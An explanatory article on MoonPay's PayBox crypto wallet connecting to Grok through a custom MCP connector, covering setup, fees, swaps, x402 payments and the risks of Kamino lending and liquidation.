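# Buying and Lending Crypto through Grok with MoonPay's PayBox

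## What did MoonPay add to Grok, and is it part of Grok Bot?

PayBox is MoonPay's wallet and payment tool for AI assistants. MoonPay is a payments company that turns ordinary money into cryptocurrency, mostly inside other companies' apps. On 31 August 2026 it announced that PayBox works in Grok, the AI assistant available on the social network X and on its own website. A user who has connected PayBox to Grok can type a request to buy, exchange, move or lend crypto. Grok prepares the transaction, and PayBox signs it after the user approves it, or automatically if it falls within limits the user has set.

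PayBox is not part of Grok Bot, which is a separate agent product from SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok (many press reports still use the older name, xAI). Grok Bot came out on 11 August, just under three weeks before MoonPay's announcement, and the similar names and close dates make the two easy to confuse.

Cryptocurrency exists as entries on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions maintained by many computers instead of a single bank. A wallet is software for holding and spending crypto. Whoever has the wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises transactions, controls the money in it. A wallet is self-custodial if the user, rather than a company, controls that key, and MoonPay describes PayBox's wallets this way. Many of the available transactions involve stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency. USDC and PYUSD, for example, are each meant to be worth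 one US dollar.

MoonPay's announcement, *PayBox Comes to Grok, Bringing Payments to More AI Conversations* (2026), gives a few sample requests. "Onramp $100 into PYUSD" means using ordinary money to buy $100 of PYUSD, a stablecoin. Swapping PYUSD to SOL exchanges it for the Solana blockchain's token, and bridging funds to Robinhood Chain moves their value to a different blockchain. A user can also ask Grok to book a flight, which need not involve trading crypto.

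### How a user connects PayBox to Grok

MoonPay lists seven steps:

1. Open the connectors page on Grok's website.
2. Select the option for a new connector.
3. Choose "Custom".
4. Name it PayBox.
5. Paste in the address of PayBox's server.
6. Add the connector.
7. Sign in to PayBox and authorise the link.

The list is written more or less for people who already have a PayBox account. MoonPay's general setup guide, *PayBox*, tells users to create the account first, register a passkey (a login secret that stays on the user's device) and create or import a wallet before turning to the AI assistant. They don't need a MoonPay account. The guide has instructions for Anthropic's assistant Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and a desktop version of PayBox, but none for Grok, so a Grok user has to work from the announcement. The announcement includes payment cards among the things PayBox links to Grok, but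 the guide lists them as coming in a future release.

A connector lets Grok use an outside service from within a conversation. Custom connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI assistant find and call another service's tools. In outline, the outside service runs a server that offers a set of tools, each for one kind of task. Once the user has pasted in the server's address and signed in, Grok retrieves the list of tools and can call them in later conversations. When the user asks for a swap, Grok picks the matching tool, fills in the amount and the two tokens, and sends the request to PayBox. PayBox then checks the request against the user's rules, gets the user's approval where the rules require it, and signs the transaction.

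This procedure is not specific to MoonPay. The company behind Grok made it available to everyone on 6 May 2026 under the name "Bring Your Own MCP", and xAI's *Connectors in web, iOS, and Android* (2026) presents it mainly as a way for teams to connect their own databases and internal software. The current guide, SpaceXAI's *Connectors*, sets one technical condition, that the server be reachable over the public internet, and describes no review of the service behind it. Other finance companies also use custom connectors. Truthifi, for example, uses one to bring a person's holdings from several brokerages into Grok, but its access to the accounts is read-only.

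MoonPay therefore needed no agreement with SpaceXAI to make PayBox work in Grok, and the person who pastes in the address decides whether to trust PayBox. Business customers are a partial exception, because an administrator has to set up a connector before anyone else in the organisation can use it.

It is also unclear whether users can trade through the Grok built into X. The main press report of the launch, *X's AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* (Grigera Naón, 2026), describes Grok as X's own chatbot and announces an era of buying crypto on social media. But users set up the connection on Grok's website, and when xAI launched connectors, it listed Grok on the web, iOS and Android as the places where they work, without separately mentioning the Grok built into X. A connection made on the website may well carry over to X, but neither MoonPay's announcement nor the connector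 guide makes this clear.

### Whether SpaceXAI endorsed it

No public statement shows SpaceXAI announcing, reviewing or endorsing PayBox. MoonPay's announcement quotes nobody from SpaceXAI, and Grigera Naón quotes only MoonPay. By contrast, when clients of the brokerage Interactive Brokers gained a link to Grok on 22 June 2026, xAI itself broke the news on X, according to Basenor's *Grok Now Connects to Interactive Brokers*. That article is not a strong source, but it reproduces the post.

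PayBox could still have entered Grok's official catalogue later. SpaceXAI maintains seven built-in connectors, for services such as Gmail and Salesforce, and offers a catalogue of others that need only a sign-in. The 10 October 2026 version of its guide doesn't list PayBox among the built-in connectors or the nine catalogue entries that SpaceXAI picks out as notable. Those nine are only a selection, so PayBox's absence from them is weak evidence that it isn't in the catalogue. MoonPay's own description is better evidence for the early weeks. *PayBox Adds Sunrise, Bringing Staking, Swapping, and Liquidity Access* (2026), which MoonPay published on 8 September about a new plugin for trading Solana tokens, still says that PayBox reaches Grok through a custom connector.

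So headlines about MoonPay launching "in" or "within" Grok are only loosely accurate. PayBox works in Grok, but the user adds it, and its presence in a conversation doesn't mean SpaceXAI has checked it.

### What Grok Bot is

Grok replies to a user inside a conversation, while Grok Bot is a set of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision and keep working after the user leaves. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes agents with their own computer in the cloud, where they sign in to the user's apps and operate them much as a person would. They can also use websites that have no MCP server or other interface for software. In SpaceXAI's examples from its own offices, one Bot updates customer records from sales call notes and another processes emailed invoices.

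At launch, Grok Bot was a beta for subscribers to three expensive plans, on desktop and iOS. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) noted the next day that SpaceXAI had not yet published documentation on how the product handles borrowed credentials or logs its actions. Much of that documentation is now on the website of Cursor, the coding-tool company whose accounts and cloud Grok Bot uses. According to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, every paid Cursor plan now includes Grok Bot, and some Grok subscribers can get it through their existing plans. Each user's Bots share one persistent cloud computer, so a login saved there for one Bot is available to the others.

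A headline about a "Grok bot" that buys crypto could refer to the chat assistant, the automated account that answers people's posts on X, or the agent product called Grok Bot. On its page at the code-sharing site GitHub, SpaceXAI itself calls the automated account "the `@grok` bot on X". MoonPay's announcement names only Grok, and the connectors page in its instructions belongs to Grok.

Grok Bot has its own ways of paying for things. On 28 August, three days before the PayBox announcement, it gained a shopping feature that uses single-use cards from Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe. Link lists Grok Bot among the agents it supports and creates a new virtual card number for every purchase. The user approves either each amount or a budget for the agent to spend. The official help page, Cursor's *Connect apps*, lists three more checkout options: Shop Pay on Shopify stores,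 X Money, and cards saved in "Vault", Grok Bot's own store for logins and cards. Vault is separate from PayBox, which MoonPay markets as a "payment vault". These options are for paying at a shop's checkout, whereas PayBox also trades and lends crypto from a wallet whose key the user controls. The help page lists the broker Robinhood as an app that Grok Bot can connect to, but doesn't mention PayBox or MoonPay.

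### Could PayBox work in Grok Bot anyway?

PayBox can probably be added to Grok Bot, which accepts custom MCP servers, though no public source shows anyone doing it. Joshi (2026), in *How to Add MCP Servers to Grok Bot*, a guide from the integration company Composio, explains that Grok Bot has no settings field for a server's address. The user instead asks for the server in chat and gives its address, confirms the name and address the Bot displays, and signs in through a card in the conversation. Joshi warns that setup steps for Grok and Grok Bot are not interchangeable, so someone who had followed MoonPay's seven steps for Grok would probably have to start again in Grok Bot.

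PayBox has no obvious restriction that would prevent Grok Bot from using it. MoonPay's *How agent connections work in PayBox* calls the product "platform-neutral" and says it is open to any agent that can hold an access key and make secure web requests. However, this only describes PayBox's design, and MoonPay has published no instructions for Grok Bot.

The other way to connect a service to Grok Bot is through a plugin from Grok Bot's marketplace. A plugin bundles a server with instructions for using it. The cloud-hosting company Railway has one, and Railway's *Grok Bot plugin* explains how to find and install it. No such page has turned up for PayBox.

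Joshi notes that a server added to Grok Bot becomes available to every Bot on the account, so a user who connects PayBox anyway could end up letting both an email Bot and an invoice Bot request payments. MoonPay recommends a separate PayBox connection for each agent, because a shared one muddles the record of which agent did what and means that cutting off one agent cuts off all of them.

### How MoonPay got here

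The Grok connection was the latest of several MoonPay products that let AI systems handle money. On 24 February 2026, MoonPay (2026) launched MoonPay Agents, command-line tools with which developers could give an AI agent a wallet and let it trade. A ChatGPT app for consumers followed in May; PYMNTS's *OpenAI and MoonPay Let ChatGPT Users Buy Crypto Without Leaving Chats* quotes MoonPay's post about it from 22 May. Despite that headline, the app gave buyers a checkout link to MoonPay's website, where they had to prove their identity and finish the purchase, the trade outlet The Paypers reported. BeInCrypto's *Can You Buy Crypto Inside ChatGPT* stresses that the app could not execute trades on its own. PayBox, which MoonPay (2026) launched for Claude and ChatGPT on 29 July, removed the need to go to the website. The project's chief engineer, Neeraj Prasad, said in The Block's *MoonPay launches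 PayBox, an AI payment vault for ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) that more AI platforms would follow within about a month. MoonPay's *PayBox Adds Kamino, Bringing Onchain Lending to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) introduced lending through Kamino, a protocol on the Solana blockchain, for those two assistants on 27 August. PayBox came to Grok on 31 August, and Solana Compass, a Solana news site, reported that the lending feature came with it.

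No public figures show how many people have PayBox accounts, how many Grok users have connected it, or the value of their transactions. In its post launching PayBox, MoonPay cited more than $50 billion in assets and over 10 million wallets, but those belong to the customers of Sodot, a key-management company that MoonPay bought earlier in 2026 and whose technology PayBox uses. The 1,700 enterprise clients in the same post are MoonPay's business customers. The Paypers and Solana Compass both repeated the Sodot figures in their reports on Grok, where readers could mistake them for PayBox usage figures.

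*MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet* (Roberts, 2026), published in Fortune before the July launch, raised doubts about demand. It noted that purchases through AI agents were growing fast but still made up a tiny share of online commerce, and that most consumers had never heard of MoonPay, while rivals such as Visa and Robinhood could offer similar tools to their existing customers. Prasad answered that people would come for what their assistant could get done, not for the wallet. Grok puts PayBox within reach of a large audience, but each user still has to find the connectors page and paste in a server address.

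## What can a user buy, swap or pay for, and what does it cost?

PayBox lets a Grok user buy crypto with ordinary money, swap tokens, move funds between blockchains and pay a limited number of online services. Buying costs the most. A user who spends $100 on PYUSD at MoonPay's maximum published card fee and then swaps it for SOL gets about 1.31 SOL, worth just under $95 at a mid-November price. MoonPay's fee accounts for $4.50 of the loss. PayBox itself has no published fee.

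All of this concerns Grok and not Grok Bot, for which MoonPay has no equivalent list.

### Supported blockchains

PayBox launched in July with eight blockchains: Solana, Ethereum, Hyperliquid, Tempo, Base, Robinhood Chain, Arbitrum and Polygon. MoonPay calls all of them except Solana "EVM-compatible", meaning they can run programs written for Ethereum. MoonPay promised more blockchains at launch, but its later announcements about Kamino, Grok and Sunrise don't mention a ninth. They introduce plugins that let users do more on Solana.

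PayBox doesn't support Bitcoin, according to MoonPay's explainer on AI payments. It also supports fewer networks than the 200-plus that Grigera Naón mentions in the press coverage. That figure refers to a separate MoonPay platform for businesses and institutions.

### Buying crypto with ordinary money

A request such as "onramp $100 into PYUSD" starts a purchase from MoonPay. The buyer passes an identity check, which MoonPay says it needs only once, and pays. MoonPay then sends the tokens to the buyer's PayBox wallet. According to MoonPay's setup guide, money never passes through PayBox's own systems, so MoonPay's ordinary crypto-selling business takes the dollars, while PayBox holds the keys to the wallet that receives the tokens. Someone can therefore open PayBox without a MoonPay account but must prove their identity to MoonPay before buying anything.

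The launch release mentions only cards and existing crypto wallets as ways to fund PayBox, although Roberts also listed bank accounts shortly before the launch. MoonPay accepts both cards and bank transfers in its wider business. Its help page for customers of partner apps, from MoonPay, gives these delivery times:

- card payments: a few minutes to a few hours
- UK bank transfers: within one business day
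- transfers within Europe's SEPA system: within three business days
- US bank transfers (ACH): four to five business days

A 2025 version of the page, MoonPay's *Partner frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, sets a minimum purchase of $20.

A Grok user will probably have to open at least one web page outside the chat to make a first purchase, although MoonPay says all this happens without leaving the conversation. The buyer has to enter card details and identity documents somewhere, and MoonPay's earlier ChatGPT app sent people to its website for this.

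### Swapping tokens

In a swap, the user usually trades with a program on the blockchain rather than with MoonPay. Many of these programs use a pool of two tokens, which other people have deposited in return for a share of the trading fees. After PayBox signs the transaction, the program takes one token from the wallet and deposits the other.

The price depends on the size of the pool. In the simplest design, the program keeps the product of the two token amounts constant. If the pool holds X PYUSD and Y SOL, someone who pays in d PYUSD receives Y × d / (X + d) SOL before fees. At the pool's starting price they would have received Y × d / X, so the trade costs them a fraction d / (X + d) of their money. For a $100 swap, that is about 0.01% if the pool holds a million PYUSD and about 1% if it holds 10,000. The price can also change between the quote and the trade. Slippage is the difference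 between the expected price and the actual one. Traders normally set a maximum, and the program cancels the swap if slippage exceeds it. MoonPay's guides don't give the maximum that PayBox uses.

Pools differ in size and price, so the route a swap takes affects the price a user gets. In May, MoonPay bought DFlow, a Solana trading platform that could help with routing. Fortune (2026) reported that DFlow handled more than $12 billion in trades in the first quarter. It is not publicly known whether PayBox sends its swaps through DFlow.

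It is unclear how well swaps worked at first. MoonPay's launch release includes "Swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL" as a command users could already type, but also lists swap routing among the company's plans. On the same day, MoonPay engineer Neeraj Prasad told The Block that PayBox would support token swaps within a month. Perhaps basic swaps worked from the start and better routing came later. By the time PayBox reached Grok, MoonPay was again presenting swaps as available.

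### The November plugins

On 17 November, EconoTimes' *Solana Names Five Projects in MoonPay PayBox Plugin Update* (2026) reported that an update had brought five Solana projects to AI agents: Jupiter, Sunrise, Collector Crypt, Kamino and Phoenix. The two-sentence report doesn't explain what any of the plugins does. At least two of the five weren't new, since MoonPay had added the lending protocol Kamino in August and Sunrise in September.

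MoonPay has publicly described only one of the other four, Sunrise. It comes from Wormhole Labs, which builds bridges between blockchains, and it brings tokens from elsewhere onto Solana with funds already in place for trading them. Through the plugin, a user can ask the AI to buy or sell a supported token or set a target price for it. MoonPay warns that orders may not go through, depending on the market and how much of the token is available.

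For the remaining three, the projects themselves give some idea of what to expect:

- **Jupiter** compares prices across many Solana exchanges and can split a swap between them to get a better result. A Jupiter plugin would most naturally improve the swaps that PayBox already offers.
- **Collector Crypt** is a marketplace for collectible trading cards, such as Pokémon cards. The physical card stays in storage while people trade a token that represents it.
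- **Phoenix** is an exchange that matches buyers' and sellers' orders. It began with ordinary token trading, and its developer has since moved into perpetual futures.

A perpetual future is a contract that follows a token's price and has no end date. It lets a trader put down, say, $100 and gain or lose as if they held $500 of the token, so a fall of about 20% can wipe out the stake. MoonPay said in July that it planned to add perpetual futures, and Prasad expected them within a month. The Phoenix plugin may provide them, but it could equally cover only ordinary trades, and MoonPay has not announced which. Users can trade with borrowed money more slowly by borrowing against their crypto on Kamino and buying more with the loan.

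It is also unclear whether everything in the update works in Grok. MoonPay names Grok in its Sunrise announcement, and Grigera Naón reported at the Grok launch that users would be able to earn interest on USDC through Kamino. EconoTimes mentions only "AI agents", not Grok, for Jupiter, Collector Crypt and Phoenix. These three probably work in Grok too, because Grok gets its list of tools from PayBox's server, so new tools can appear without any change by SpaceXAI. A user can check by asking Grok which PayBox tools it has.

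### Bridging to another blockchain

Tokens can't leave the blockchain they exist on, so a bridge gives the user equivalent tokens on another blockchain. In a common design, a program on the first blockchain locks or destroys the user's tokens. A group of computers confirms this to a program on the second blockchain, which releases or creates the same amount. Other bridges hold funds on both blockchains and pay the user from those on the second. MoonPay doesn't say which bridge PayBox uses or what that bridge charges. Users typically pay a network fee plus whatever the bridge charges.

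Bridging takes more steps than a swap and can fail between them. MoonPay acknowledges in its explainer that when a multi-step transaction fails halfway, a user who never knew the route will find it hard to tell where the money is.

### Paying an online service

PayBox pays online services through x402, a standard that Coinbase announced in May 2025 and that the Linux Foundation now governs. Web servers answer every request with a status code, such as 404 for "Not Found". x402 is named after code 402, which the designers of the web reserved for "Payment Required" and which then went unused for about thirty years.

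Under x402, a server that charges for a request replies with the code 402 and a price. The buyer's software authorises the payment and resends the request with proof of payment, and the server delivers what the buyer requested. Instructions from Base, the blockchain, for a wallet called Sponge describe the same cycle, in which the wallet detects the 402 reply, pays in USDC and retries. PayBox also checks the user's approval rules before the payment. The buyer doesn't need an account with the seller, so x402 is well suited to software that needs a single weather forecast or database search. According to Implexa's *x402 Payment Protocol*, a set of instructions for AI agents, the standard adds no fee of its own, so the buyer pays the seller's price and any network fee.

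Users can also pay for flights and restaurant reservations through x402. The Block names three services that PayBox could pay at launch: AgentRes.dev for restaurants, BRIJ.fi for flights and Purch.xyz for shopping. Roberts also names Brij for flights, but says users pay Resy, a large reservation service, to hold a table. AgentRes.dev may be a go-between for Resy, though neither report says so. The merchant, or a service acting for it, must be set up to take payments from AI agents. MoonPay's explainer tells readers not to expect an assistant that can shop the whole internet.

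### Payment cards

MoonPay's announcements describe payment cards as a working part of PayBox. The launch release says users can store a card and let an AI spend from it through a Visa system that hides the card number. But MoonPay's *PayBox FAQs* that day put card support in "Phase 2". In late November, four months later, the setup guide still called card support a future release and told users that only wallets and secrets (such as passwords) were available.

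The help pages are the better evidence because customers follow them as instructions, and MoonPay has little reason to tell customers that a working feature is missing. The pages could be out of date, but until MoonPay changes them, a Grok user should assume that PayBox can't yet pay a shop by card.

A user may still be able to buy crypto with a card, since they would pay MoonPay directly and PayBox wouldn't need to store the card.

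### What $100 becomes

The May 2026 version of *Pricing Disclosure*, published by MoonPay's European company, lists a MoonPay fee for buying crypto of up to 4.5% by card and up to 1% by bank transfer, with a minimum of €3.99 on small orders. MoonPay adds a variable network fee for sending the tokens. Some partner companies add an "ecosystem fee", typically 0% to 2% and never more than 10%. MoonPay can also build a margin, or spread, into the token's price, although for dollar stablecoins it starts from a price of exactly $1. American customers may face different terms, but a general MoonPay help page from 2025, *What is the breakdown of fees per transaction?*, gives a similar range of 1% to 4.5%.

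The table below shows what happens to $100 in MoonPay's two sample requests, first into PYUSD and then into SOL. It uses the maximum percentages and treats the €3.99 minimum as $3.99. It assumes a 10-cent network fee on the purchase, no spread or ecosystem fee, and a 0.5% loss in the swap from slippage and the exchange's charges. The SOL price is $72.34, which EconoTimes reported for the morning of 17 November 2026.

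| | Card | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| User pays | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| MoonPay fee | $4.50 | $3.99 |
| Network fee (assumed) | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| PYUSD delivered | 95.40 | 95.91 |
| Lost in the swap (0.5%) | $0.48 | $0.48 |
| SOL received | 1.312 | 1.319 |

With no costs, $100 would have bought 1.382 SOL. The card buyer gets about 5% less, and a 2% ecosystem fee would reduce the card buyer's amount to 1.285 SOL.

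On a $100 order, a bank transfer saves only 51 cents over a card, because 1% of $100 is far below the $3.99 minimum fee. On a $1,000 order, the maximum fee is $10 by bank transfer and $45 by card. The minimum fee is about 20% of a $20 purchase and about 8% of the $50 stablecoin purchase that MoonPay's explainer suggests as a first test.

PYUSD is cheaper to get through PayPal, which charges no fee to buy or sell its own stablecoin. Someone who already uses PayPal for crypto could buy PYUSD there and send it to their PayBox wallet, paying only for the transfer.

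### Whether PayBox adds a fee

MoonPay's announcements and help pages about PayBox don't list a subscription or per-transaction charge for using it, but they don't describe it as free either. MoonPay could add a charge without changing its fee structure much, since its system for developers already has a separate line for an ecosystem fee, according to its documentation. In a swap, an app can also take its share out of the exchange rate, where the user is less likely to notice it.

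According to the explainer, PayBox shows the fees before the user approves anything. The setup guide doesn't list fees among the details on the approval screen, but they may appear in the conversation with Grok instead. For a swap, the most useful check is to compare the amount of SOL offered with the amount the market price would give.

### Why a wallet needs some of the network's own token

Every blockchain charges a transaction fee on top of the amount sent, and most accept only their own token, which is SOL on Solana and ether on Ethereum, Base and Arbitrum. A wallet that holds $1,000 of PYUSD on Solana but no SOL normally can't send any of it, even though the fee would usually be less than a cent. MoonPay's setup guide says to check whether the wallet holds the right token for fees when the assistant can read a balance but a request won't go through.

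MoonPay's own sample requests could run into this problem. A new user who types "onramp $100 into PYUSD" receives only PYUSD. The next request, to swap it to SOL, needs SOL for the fee, so it would fail unless PayBox or the exchange covers the fee, and MoonPay doesn't say that either does. The same can happen after a bridge, if the funds arrive on a blockchain where the wallet has none of the token used to pay fees.

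Payments through x402 can be an exception. In one version for the Base blockchain, described by Implexa, the buyer only signs a message and doesn't need ether, because a separate service submits the payment to the blockchain. PayBox may or may not work this way.

For someone who wants SOL, buying it directly is simplest. This avoids a swap and its costs, and leaves SOL in the wallet to pay later fees. MoonPay may still include a spread in the SOL price.

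## How does lending through Kamino work, and who can use it?

Grok users who lend through Kamino put their crypto into a shared pool controlled by a program on the Solana blockchain. MoonPay and SpaceXAI don't borrow the money or promise to repay it, and there is no deposit insurance. If borrowers pay 8% a year and have borrowed 80% of the pool, someone who lends $500 of USDC earns about $27 a year. People in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia can't use the feature, and this restriction almost certainly applies in Grok as well as in ChatGPT and Claude.

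All of this concerns Grok. MoonPay hasn't announced Kamino lending for Grok Bot.

### Supplying USDC

MoonPay's sample command is "lend $500 USDC on Kamino". Once PayBox has signed the deposit, Kamino's program moves the USDC from the wallet into the pool, and the wallet receives kUSDC tokens as a receipt. According to Kamino's guide for lenders, the number of kUSDC stays the same, but each one can be exchanged for more USDC as borrowers pay interest. If a kUSDC is worth 1.00 USDC on the day of the deposit and 1.05 USDC a year later, 500 of them can then be exchanged for 525 USDC.

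All the interest comes from borrowers, who draw on the same pool. No lender has a particular borrower. What a lender earns depends on the rate borrowers pay, how much of the pool they have taken and how much of the interest Kamino keeps:

supply rate = borrowing rate × share of the pool lent out × (1 − Kamino's cut)

Kamino's *How interest rates work* lists the cut taken from borrowers' interest as 15% for USDC in its main market, 11% for SOL there, and 20% for USDC in two of its other markets. If borrowers pay 8% and 80% of the pool is lent out, a USDC lender in the main market earns 8% × 0.80 × 0.85 = 5.44%, or $27.20 a year on $500. The 8% is an example, since the rate changes with demand. The 80% is at the low end of the range Kamino typically aims for with stablecoins.

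Kamino's examples can make the return look higher than it is. On the same page about interest rates, Kamino estimates that lenders earn 5.6% when borrowers pay 8% and 70% of the pool is lent out. That estimate leaves out the cut, which lowers the return to 4.76%.

The fee for buying USDC can also take months of interest to recover. At MoonPay's maximum card fee of 4.5%, buying $500 of USDC costs $22.50 in fees, or about ten months of interest at 5.44%. The maximum fee for a bank transfer is $5, or a little over two months of interest. Lending for a few weeks therefore makes sense only for someone who already has USDC.

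### Which pool the money goes into

Kamino is large by Solana's standards. In late August 2026 it held about $1.3 billion and had about $1 billion in active loans, according to DeFiLlama data that Solana Compass cited. It has several separate markets, which accept different tokens as collateral and so expose lenders to different risks. It keeps adding markets. NewsBTC's *Kamino Opens Solana Lending Market for Backpack Tokenized Equity Collateral* (2026) reported on 30 October that a dedicated market would let eligible users borrow against tokens representing company shares.

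Kamino also offers vaults, in which a manager called a "curator" spreads deposits over several markets and may charge fees. According to Kamino's guide to vault risks, vaults keep 5–10% of their money unlent for instant withdrawals. The curator can move the rest without asking depositors.

MoonPay hasn't published which market or vault PayBox uses. Its sample command suggests an ordinary deposit into a lending pool, but Solana Compass calls the feature "Kamino Earn", a name Kamino uses for its vaults. A user can ask Grok which market or vault it will use before approving the deposit, then look up the rate and collateral on Kamino's website.

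### Why a withdrawal can stall

A lender can withdraw at any time as long as the pool has enough USDC that nobody has borrowed. If a pool has $1 million in deposits and borrowers have taken $800,000, lenders can withdraw only $200,000 between them. Other lenders then have to wait for loan repayments or new deposits. They still earn interest while they wait and haven't lost anything yet, but they can't leave even if something is going wrong.

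Kamino tries to prevent this by raising the borrowing rate steeply once the pool passes a target. In an example from Kamino's guide, borrowers pay 5% when 80% of the pool is lent out and 150% when 95% is. Between those points the rate rises in a straight line, so at 85% it is:

5% + (150% − 5%) × (85 − 80) / (95 − 80) = 53.3%

At that price borrowers have a strong reason to repay. Lenders would earn about 38.5% after a 15% cut, which should attract new deposits.

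The guide's conclusion that "lenders can always access their funds" is too strong. It later acknowledges that borrowers may be unable to repay in a crash, and that an attacker could borrow the whole pool and pay the high rate to keep other people's money locked in. A pool can also be fully lent out without the rate rising much. The crypto data company Dune described a Kamino market for USDG, another dollar stablecoin, that was 100% lent out while paying lenders only about 1.78%. With a 15% cut taken from the interest, borrowers there would have been paying roughly 2.1%, which gave them little reason to repay quickly. Each pool has its own rate curve, so the steep one in the guide may not apply to the pool a user lends to.

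### Borrowing against SOL

MoonPay's other sample command is "borrow against my SOL". The user pledges SOL as collateral and receives a loan, usually in a stablecoin such as USDC. This lets them spend dollars without selling the SOL. Kamino doesn't check the borrower's credit or identity and has no legal claim on them, so the collateral has to be worth more than the loan.

For each type of collateral, Kamino sets a liquidation threshold, the highest share of the collateral's value that the debt may reach. Once the debt goes above it, other people can repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral. The price at which this happens is:

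liquidation price = debt ÷ (tokens pledged × liquidation threshold)

Suppose a user pledges 10 SOL at $80 each and borrows $400, with an assumed liquidation threshold of 75%. The liquidation price is $400 ÷ (10 × 0.75) = $53.33, so SOL has to fall by a third before the loan can be liquidated. Kamino sets a threshold for each token and can change it, so a borrower needs the current figure for their market.

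Interest raises the liquidation price over time. At 8% a year, if the user does nothing, the $400 debt becomes $432 after twelve months and the liquidation price rises to $57.60. The rate is normally variable, so the debt can grow faster. When someone borrows a token that Kamino considers risky, the program counts the debt at more than its market value, which brings liquidation closer.

A fall of a third is plausible for SOL. The price ticker on Lyon's *Pump Fun's Kimchi partnership has turned into chaos* (2026) showed SOL at $104 on 23 October, and the one on Basis Desk's *Jupiter Adds Bullish Stock as Collateral on Solana* (2026) showed it at $71.45 on 16 November, 31% lower. Someone who borrowed $520 against 10 SOL at the October price, the same proportions as in the example, would have had a liquidation price of $69.33, only 3% below the November price. If they had borrowed $540, their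 liquidation price would have been $72, above the November price.

### What happens in a liquidation

Automated programs called liquidators monitor every loan and act without a grace period when one crosses the threshold. The liquidator repays part of the debt and takes SOL of equal value, plus a penalty, from the borrower's collateral. The borrower keeps the money they borrowed.

Kamino has published two different sets of figures for how much a liquidator can take. One is in Kamino's guide for borrowers, the other in Kamino's guide for people who set up their own lending markets:

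| | Guide for borrowers | Guide for market operators |
|---|---|---|
| Debt repaid per round | 10% | up to 25% by default |
| Lowest penalty | 0.1% | 3–5% for SOL |
| Highest penalty | 10% | 7–10% for SOL |

The borrowers' guide is more likely to describe Kamino's main market, while the operators' guide gives defaults and suggested values. But a loan follows the settings of its particular market, so a borrower shouldn't rely on the 0.1% figure.

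In the example, SOL has fallen to $53.33 and the user's 10 SOL are worth $533. Under the first set of figures, a prompt liquidator repays $40 of the debt and takes $40.04 of SOL. Under the second, with a 5% penalty, the liquidator repays $100 and takes $105 of SOL. Either repayment brings the debt back below 75% of the remaining collateral, so the liquidation stops unless SOL keeps falling. A borrower can also stop it between rounds by repaying some of the debt or pledging more SOL.

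Small loans may be liquidated all at once instead of in several rounds. The operators' guide describes a minimum size below which a liquidator can close the whole loan, since partial liquidations of tiny positions aren't worth the trouble. If a $400 loan fell below that minimum and the penalty was 5%, the liquidator would take $420 of SOL, leaving the user with about $113 of SOL and the $400 they had borrowed. The penalty is only $20, but the user may lose more from having most of their SOL sold near a low if the price later recovers.

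On 5 and 6 February 2026, SOL fell from $92 to $76, and liquidators took $19.36 million of collateral from 30,030 wallets, according to Kamino. That averages about $645 per wallet, so many of these borrowers were probably ordinary users. 99.6% of the liquidations hit loans in which the collateral and the debt were different kinds of asset, such as USDC borrowed against SOL. MoonPay's sample command would open this kind of loan.

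Kamino has another way of shrinking loans, which it has never used. If a token becomes too hard to sell, Kamino's Risk Council can vote to reduce the amount of that token in the system. Borrowers then have 72 hours to reduce their loans without a penalty. After that, the program starts reducing them by force, beginning with the riskiest. Kamino promises to notify everyone affected, but it isn't clear how the notice would reach someone who has only used Kamino through Grok.

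The same goes for ordinary price falls. Crowdfund Insider's *MoonPay Adds Kamino to PayBox, Letting ChatGPT and Claude Manage Solana Lending* notes that one sentence in a chat can open a position that needs ongoing attention. MoonPay's announcements don't mention any warning when a loan nears liquidation. Until MoonPay announces one, a borrower should work out the liquidation price at the start and set a price alert elsewhere.

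### What a lender could lose

Lenders depend on liquidations working. If collateral loses value too fast, or nobody wants to buy it, liquidators can't recover the full debt. Kamino spreads the unrecovered amount, called "bad debt", across the pool's lenders. In a $100 million pool with $2 million of bad debt, each lender would lose 2%. Someone who had lent $500 would lose $10, which is more than four months of interest at 5.44%.

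Kamino reports no bad debt since it began operating in November 2023. It lists five periods of market stress between February 2025 and February 2026, and in each one liquidators took between $4.1 million and $22.1 million of collateral. This is good evidence that the system can cope with a sharp fall in major tokens, but weaker evidence that it can cope with a token that suddenly can't be sold. The list also ends before SOL's fall in October and November 2026.

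**Faulty code** in Kamino's program could let a thief empty the pool. Kamino's guide gives the example of Euler Finance, a lending protocol that lost $197 million this way in 2023. Kamino's *Security* lists 18 external audits by five firms, with no critical vulnerabilities, and a reward of up to $1.5 million for reporting bugs. It also lists four formal verifications, the most recent from 6 October 2025. These are mathematical proofs that code has certain properties, such as never letting anyone borrow more than their collateral allows. Kamino says it has run for three years without an incident and that outside firms also review changes to the code as it makes them. None of the listed reports covers MoonPay's plugin, which prepares the transactions. Lenders are also exposed to bugs in the tokens that borrowers pledge, because every loan against a token becomes bad debt if a bug makes that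 token worthless.

**Wrong price feeds.** Kamino's program relies on services called oracles for market prices. According to *Risk Factors* by Galaxy, an investment firm that manages lending on Kamino and similar protocols, lenders may lose money if the reported price is too high, because the program fails to liquidate a bad loan. If the price is too low, the program liquidates a borrower who had enough collateral. In 2022, Mango Markets lost $114 million to someone who manipulated its prices. Kamino uses several oracles and reports no successful attack on them. Its bug rewards cover attacks that manipulate an outside oracle, but not other incorrect data from one, according to the rules on the bounty platform Immunefi.

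**The stablecoin could lose its value.** Kamino owes the lender USDC, not dollars. If USDC fell to 95 cents and stayed there, a lender's 527.20 USDC after a year would be worth $500.84, erasing almost all the interest. Many lenders would probably try to withdraw at once, which is when the pool is most likely to run out.

**Kamino deposits have no state-backed guarantee**, unlike bank deposits in many countries, which are guaranteed up to a limit. Kamino also has no insurance fund for its lending markets. In some vaults, the curator locks up their own money to compensate depositors for bad debt, which Kamino calls an Insurance Pool. These pools are optional, and each helps only people who lend through that vault.

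### Which countries are excluded

Press reports seem contradictory about where lending is available. Grigera Naón calls the Grok service global and says its users will be able to earn interest on USDC through Kamino, but says the lending feature for ChatGPT and Claude is limited to people outside the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia.

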